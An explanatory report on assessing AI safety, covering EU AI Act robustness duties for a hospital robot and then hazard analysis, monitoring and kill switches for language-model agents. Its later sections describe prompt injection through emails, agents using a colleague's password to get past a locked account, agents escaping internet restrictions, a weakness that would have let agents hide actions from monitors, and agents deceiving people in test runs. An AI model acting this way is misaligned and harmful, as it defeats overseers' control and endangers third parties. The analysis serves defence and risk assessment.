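The European Commission's *Article 15* requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and providers must declare the accuracy in the instructions. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when it interacts with people. Providers may achieve robustness through "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans".

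The word "may" appears twice, so a fail-safe plan is optional under Article 15. A provider without one would still have to show in some other way that the system is as resilient as possible, which would be hard for a robot that moves among patients. The wording also mixes fail-safe design with redundancy, which engineers treat as separate ideas. For example, a robot that brakes when its only camera fails is fail-safe for that fault but has no redundant camera. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) is one attempt to connect the legal terms with machine learning research.

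### When the duties apply

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Type of high-risk AI | Original date | Present date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as marking exams | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
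| AI in products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A robot that carries meals is probably machinery, and the Omnibus also changed how the Act applies to machinery. According to a summary published by the Northern Ireland Assembly, the Act's high-risk requirements would previously have applied to such machines directly. Now the Commission has to write corresponding requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The Regulation itself applies from 20 January 2027, according to IBF Solutions, a machinery safety company. The robot's makers could therefore be subject to the new machinery rules for about a year and a half before the additional AI requirements apply.

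The Omnibus also clarifies an exemption for older designs. If a provider lawfully sells at least one unit before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption could discourage improvements, because a company that retrains an old detector to find crouching people might lose an exemption it would have kept by leaving the gap alone. Whether this happens largely depends on whether authorities treat retraining as a significant change.

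### Harmonised standards and IEEE 7009

"Appropriate" and "acceptable" are hard to design to, so the EU relies for the detail on harmonised standards, which European standardisation organisations write at the Commission's request. Following a standard is voluntary, but it gives a provider a **presumption of conformity**, meaning authorities presume the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

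*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes what these standards should contain. They should address risks to people's health, safety and rights, whereas existing international standards on AI tend to protect the organisation that uses it. The new standards should cover the product's whole life, and they need firm requirements, because a document that contains only guidance can't give a presumption of conformity. ISO/IEC TR 5469 therefore can't give one in its present form.

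According to the Joint Research Centre, harmonised standards should set out how a provider chooses accuracy thresholds and risk measures and shows through tests that they work. It doesn't expect standards to prescribe these for every system. Even a good standard therefore won't specify how many collisions the hospital should accept, and the provider would still have to justify its 5 per million.

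Drafting has been slow. The European Commission expected the first of these standards in 2026, and must then check each one against the Act before listing it in the EU's Official Journal.

Following IEEE 7009 doesn't give a manufacturer a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act. Under *Article 40* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), only harmonised standards listed in the Official Journal can do that. CEN, CENELEC and ETSI write harmonised standards, whereas IEEE published IEEE 7009 itself. One of those three organisations could adopt some or all of its content, but the Commission would still have to list the resulting standard. Until then, a manufacturer could include work done under IEEE 7009 in its evidence, but would have to show separately how that work satisfies the law.

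The Commission's 2023 review of IEEE standards did not examine it either. Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023), in *AI Watch*, analysed eight IEEE documents to see which could support the future Act. Five were standards or drafts on ethical design, transparency, bias, human well-being and the evaluation of deep learning, and the other three were sets of certification criteria. Two experts assessed each document separately and then agreed on a result.

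The draft of IEEE 7009 was unfinished at the time, but that doesn't fully explain why the review left it out, because the review included other unfinished drafts that IEEE had shared. Soler Garrido and colleagues even named robustness among the subjects on which they particularly wanted mature standards. They left open reviewing more of the series later, so the omission isn't a judgement on the quality of IEEE 7009. Their favourable comments on other IEEE standards aren't an endorsement of it either.

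## Assessing agents built on large language models

Unlike the hospital robot, a software agent built on a large language model may not have a single job, a known workplace or places where it can safely stop. A large language model is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to produce text. In an agent, ordinary software gives the model a goal and a set of tools. The model writes an action, such as opening a file or sending an email. The software carries it out and returns the result to the model as text. This repeats until the model outputs a message that the task is finished.

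Suppose the robot's manufacturer gives such an agent access to the company's files and email to handle orders for spare parts. A clerk types "sort out the overdue brake-pad orders" and goes to lunch.

### The system and its operating conditions

An engineer first has to define the system to analyse. It has to include the language model, the tools, the agent's passwords and permissions, and the clerk, because the same model can be harmless or dangerous depending on what it can open and send. The manufacturer probably rents the model from another company, which may replace it with a version that nobody at the manufacturer has tested.

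An agent's permissions can also extend further than anyone intended. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) looked for weaknesses in an agent made by OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team found a way to control the computers that the agent could use in a session and to impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in. A hazard analysis of that agent would have to include those websites, although they don't appear on any diagram of the product.

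The next step is to state the operational design domain. Khlaaf proposes this for general-purpose AI because the models have so many possible uses that assessing their risks without a defined domain is "intractable". The manufacturer can define much of its agent's domain through permissions, which could limit the agent to orders under £500 from existing customers and to an hour on each task. But the manufacturer can't define the text that the agent will read, because anyone with the address can send it an email. Testers also have no scale for varying the wording of a message in small steps, as they can with the amount of fog in a picture.

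The manufacturer also has to enforce the domain. An instruction telling the agent to "email only customers and suppliers" depends on the learned component it is supposed to restrain. A mail server that rejects all other addresses works like an interlock, because it enforces the limit whatever the model writes.

Open-ended tasks make the domain harder to state. "Sort out" doesn't specify whether the agent may cancel an order or buy from a competitor. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the persistence of long-running models gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions. If a task takes 200 actions, and each has a 0.1% chance of going beyond what the clerk wanted, there is an 18% chance (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰) that at least one will. This assumes the actions are independent, which they probably aren't. An agent that misreads the task at the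 third action may base the other 197 on the same mistake. Fewer tasks would then go wrong, but the failures would be worse.

### Failure modes and their effects

A short FMEA table for the agent might look like this:

| Failure mode | Possible cause | Effect | Can the company undo it? | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders the wrong part | Out-of-date parts list | A hospital's robot stays out of service | Usually, by cancelling the order | Clerk approves orders |
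| Deletes current records | Vague instruction to "tidy up" | Staff can't tell which robots need repairs | Yes, from a backup | Backups that the agent can't reach |
| Sends a file to the wrong hospital | Two customers with similar names | Discloses an accident report that names a patient | No | Clerk approves attachments |
| Follows instructions hidden in an email | Model treats a stranger's text as a command | Sends confidential files to an attacker | No | Server rejects unknown addresses |
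| Gets round an obstacle without permission | Supplier has locked the company's account | Places the order with a colleague's password | Partly | Narrow permissions and a monitor |

The column on undoing the effect matters more for an agent than for many machines. Deleting a file and revealing a patient's name to a stranger may be equally likely and look equally serious at first, but the company can undo only the deletion, by restoring the file from a backup.

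In **prompt injection**, someone hides instructions in text that a model will read. The model receives both a clerk's request and a stranger's email as text, so it can treat a sentence in the email as a command.

FMEA is poorly suited to the case of the colleague's password. The agent opens a shared file, finds the password, logs in and places the order. Every tool works as its makers intended, so no component has failed. An engineer using STPA is more likely to find this case because she has to ask when the command "log in" would be unsafe. Khlaaf's objection to analysing parts therefore applies more strongly here than to the hospital robot.

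Weaknesses can also be more serious in combination than separately. CAISI's team at first thought the weaknesses it had found were useless to an attacker, because OpenAI's other protections blocked them. The team then combined them with a hijacking attack on the agent itself, and the combined attack worked about half the time. An engineer who assessed each weakness separately might well have rated them all low.

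The effects of an agent's actions have no obvious end point. An email to a supplier may trigger an automatic order, which another company's software then processes. One workable rule is to trace an effect until the manufacturer can no longer reverse it, and to rate its severity by the worst plausible result after that point.

### Detecting an agent's failures

An hourly limit on emails can catch an agent that sends 300 of them, but not one that sends a single wrong attachment. Opening a shared file and logging in to a supplier's website each look normal alone, so a monitor has to examine the sequence of actions. OpenAI added this kind of monitoring in July 2026, after employees using a long-running model saw failures that the company's earlier tests hadn't covered. The company paused access to the model, wrote new tests, and then restored limited access.

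OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a larger system, in which simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity whenever it produces text. They pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and its available reasoning. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. Using models to monitor other models could introduce a common-cause failure. If a model monitors the manufacturer's agent by reading the same emails, one hidden instruction might mislead both, a weakness that a mail server doesn't have if it only checks addresses.

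### Stopping and undoing

A software agent can stop almost at once, but stopping doesn't always leave it in a safe state. It may have cancelled an order with one supplier without yet placing it with another, and stopping doesn't recall emails it has already sent.

The manufacturer can make some actions reversible by delaying them. Suppose the mail server holds every outgoing message for ten minutes. If a monitor takes four minutes to raise an alarm and the clerk takes three to respond, she can still cancel the message. She can't do so if she is at lunch, so the alarm should freeze the outbox automatically.

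OpenAI attempted something similar on a much larger scale in 2026, when it paused some of its training and tool use. Its August statement refers to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and doesn't mention IEEE 7009. The pauses are still a useful test of what a safe state could mean for agents.

In July, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests bypassed their internet restrictions and accessed systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused research in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI took these steps because of both the incident and early evidence that Astra, a model in development, might reach its "Critical" threshold for cyberattack capability.

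The pause was closer to degraded operation than to a complete stop. OpenAI soon restored a restricted way to run code and then considered each project separately. In September, it confirmed that the pause had not halted all research.

That month, a research model found a gap in its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. A monitor detected this and a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and other work involving tool use for its most capable models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* gives a different trigger for the pause.

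OpenAI hasn't said how much the pauses cost. In its August statement, it cited "great cost and delays" from the tighter security and estimated that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. The September pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October 2026 with internet access blocked. It had first used its own agents to attack the new defences, and fixed the flaws that let them escape their restricted environments and reach the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reports that an outside review by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says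 it has patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

A pause meets only part of the definition of a safe state. It prevents new actions but doesn't reverse earlier ones, and OpenAI has had to inform more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to resume, whereas a hospital would want more than the manufacturer's word before letting a robot back on the ward after a collision.

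OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central stop that the company introduced for its research in November. Each job needs this system's authorisation to get output from a model. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that if the system itself fails, all requests are refused, much as the robot's springs apply its brakes when the power fails.

The system cuts off a job within 35 seconds of receiving the instruction. Under the August procedures, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring picked up a concern, and staff then had up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. An agent that acted every ten seconds could take 360 actions in that hour, and only three or four more during the 35-second cutoff. Shortening the alert and review stages would therefore help far more than speeding up the cutoff. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*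 also reports that the underlying program may keep running without the model, and that OpenAI has published no independent test results or figures on false alarms.

### What 10 runs in 122 means

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has incidentally measured how often some agents went beyond their task. In July 2026 it ran a hacking challenge on simulated networks 122 times, using seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations, including attempts to deceive them. AISI has found no evidence that this caused harm.

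Ten runs in 122 is 8.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4.5% to 14.4%. That interval assumes that every run had the same chance of such an action and that no run affected another. Neither assumption holds. AISI traced 17 of the 19 actions to one model and the other two to a single run of another, which gives this breakdown:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
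|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

The overall rate therefore depends on how often AISI ran each model. If AISI had run all seven equally often and each model's rate had stayed the same, the overall rate would have been 3.4%.

The runs also affected each other, because one agent left accounts and files online that later agents found and used. If the runs behaved alike in groups of four, the 122 runs would provide only about as much information as 30 independent runs, and the interval would widen to roughly 2.6% to 23%.

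The test conditions were unlike normal use. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, and it hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge look impossible to solve as intended. But some agents with the right instructions also went beyond the task, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation. AISI can't yet say how likely the behaviour is elsewhere, or how far the agents treated the exercise as fiction.

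The robot's manufacturer therefore shouldn't multiply 8.2% by its number of orders. But the test is good evidence that agents sometimes work around an obstacle without permission, so that failure mode belongs in the FMEA table. To estimate how often its own agent does this, the manufacturer would have to test that agent with its real tools and typical tasks. By the rule of three, it would need 3,000 independent tasks without a violation to show a rate below one in 1,000.

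The actions began on 25 July, but AISI discovered them only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual outgoing data. AISI then stopped every run within an hour. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* quotes Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, as saying that detection after the fact "will not be enough". AISI is now introducing monitoring that can block actions as they happen.

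### Three proposals for assessing AI risk

A test rate covers only the behaviour that testers looked for or happened to notice. Three proposals for broader assessments start from different places.

In a position paper, Khlaaf proposes that developers first define the operational design domain, meaning the conditions of use, and then look for hazards within it using a method for whole systems, such as one based on the US military safety standard MIL-STD-882E. The paper became available as a preprint in June 2026 but dates from March 2023, before most of today's agents existed. It illustrates the approach with examples but doesn't test it on a working agent.

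*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes a method adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aerospace. Assessors start from the AI system's capabilities, knowledge and possible actions, and trace how each could lead to harm in society. They place the likelihood and severity of each harm in broad bands, typically orders of magnitude, and record their assumptions. Wisakanto and colleagues have turned the method into a workbook that produces a risk report card, but their summary gives no results for a named AI system.

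*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) starts with a scenario that traces each step from hazard to harm. Assessors then estimate the likelihood and severity of the harm, allowing for steps that depend on one another. A high score on a hacking test is only an input to this estimate, because it measures what a model can do and not how often that causes harm. Touzet and colleagues reviewed practice in five industries, including aviation and submarine operations. They suggest that developers model the risks, independent experts audit the results, and regulators compare them with set limits. The paper doesn't list a trial on an AI system among its contributions.

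The proposals conflict over older methods. Khlaaf objects to both FMEA and fault trees, while Touzet and colleagues want to adapt them. Wisakanto and colleagues partly agree with Khlaaf, arguing that nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates and that an AI system may fail in new ways that no diagram includes. This is a strong argument against calculating an agent's failure rate from those of its parts but, as with the robot, a weaker one against an FMEA table without rates.

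Khlaaf's starting point is probably the most useful for the manufacturer because the manufacturer controls what its agent may do. The developer of the underlying model can't know all the ways its customers will use the model, so it has more reason to start from capabilities.

### For and against numerical estimates

The best argument for using numbers is that people have to decide which risks to reduce, and words such as "occasional" can hide disagreement about how often a failure will happen. A clerk may take the word to mean once a month and a lawyer once in ten years. Broad numerical ranges let them compare their views without claiming to know an exact probability.

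Suppose the manufacturer makes these estimates for instructions hidden in emails:

- The agent receives 10 to 100 such emails a year.
- It follows 1% to 10% of them.
- Between 10% and 100% of those lead to a leak of confidential files.

Multiplying the lowest figures gives one leak in 100 years, and multiplying the highest gives ten a year. That range is arguably useless for deciding whether the risk is acceptable, but the calculation shows what to measure. If the agent ignored the hidden instructions in 3,000 independent test emails, the manufacturer could use 0.1% as the upper limit for the share of such instructions it follows, and the highest estimate would fall to one leak in ten years.

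That result holds only if future attacks resemble the test emails, and attackers look for ones that don't. CAISI's attack seemed useless until the team found the right combination, and then it worked half the time. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can also understate the risk, because an attacker who can write a convincing instruction has probably planned how to get the files out too. The total also leaves out any scenario that nobody has thought of, however likely it is.

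Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries combine estimates with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. They want the same for AI but concede that strong guarantees are difficult because current models are opaque. The manufacturer can still get some guarantees from the software around the model. If the file server never lets the agent open accident reports, a hidden instruction in an email can't make the agent send one, so the manufacturer doesn't have to estimate how persuasive such emails will be.
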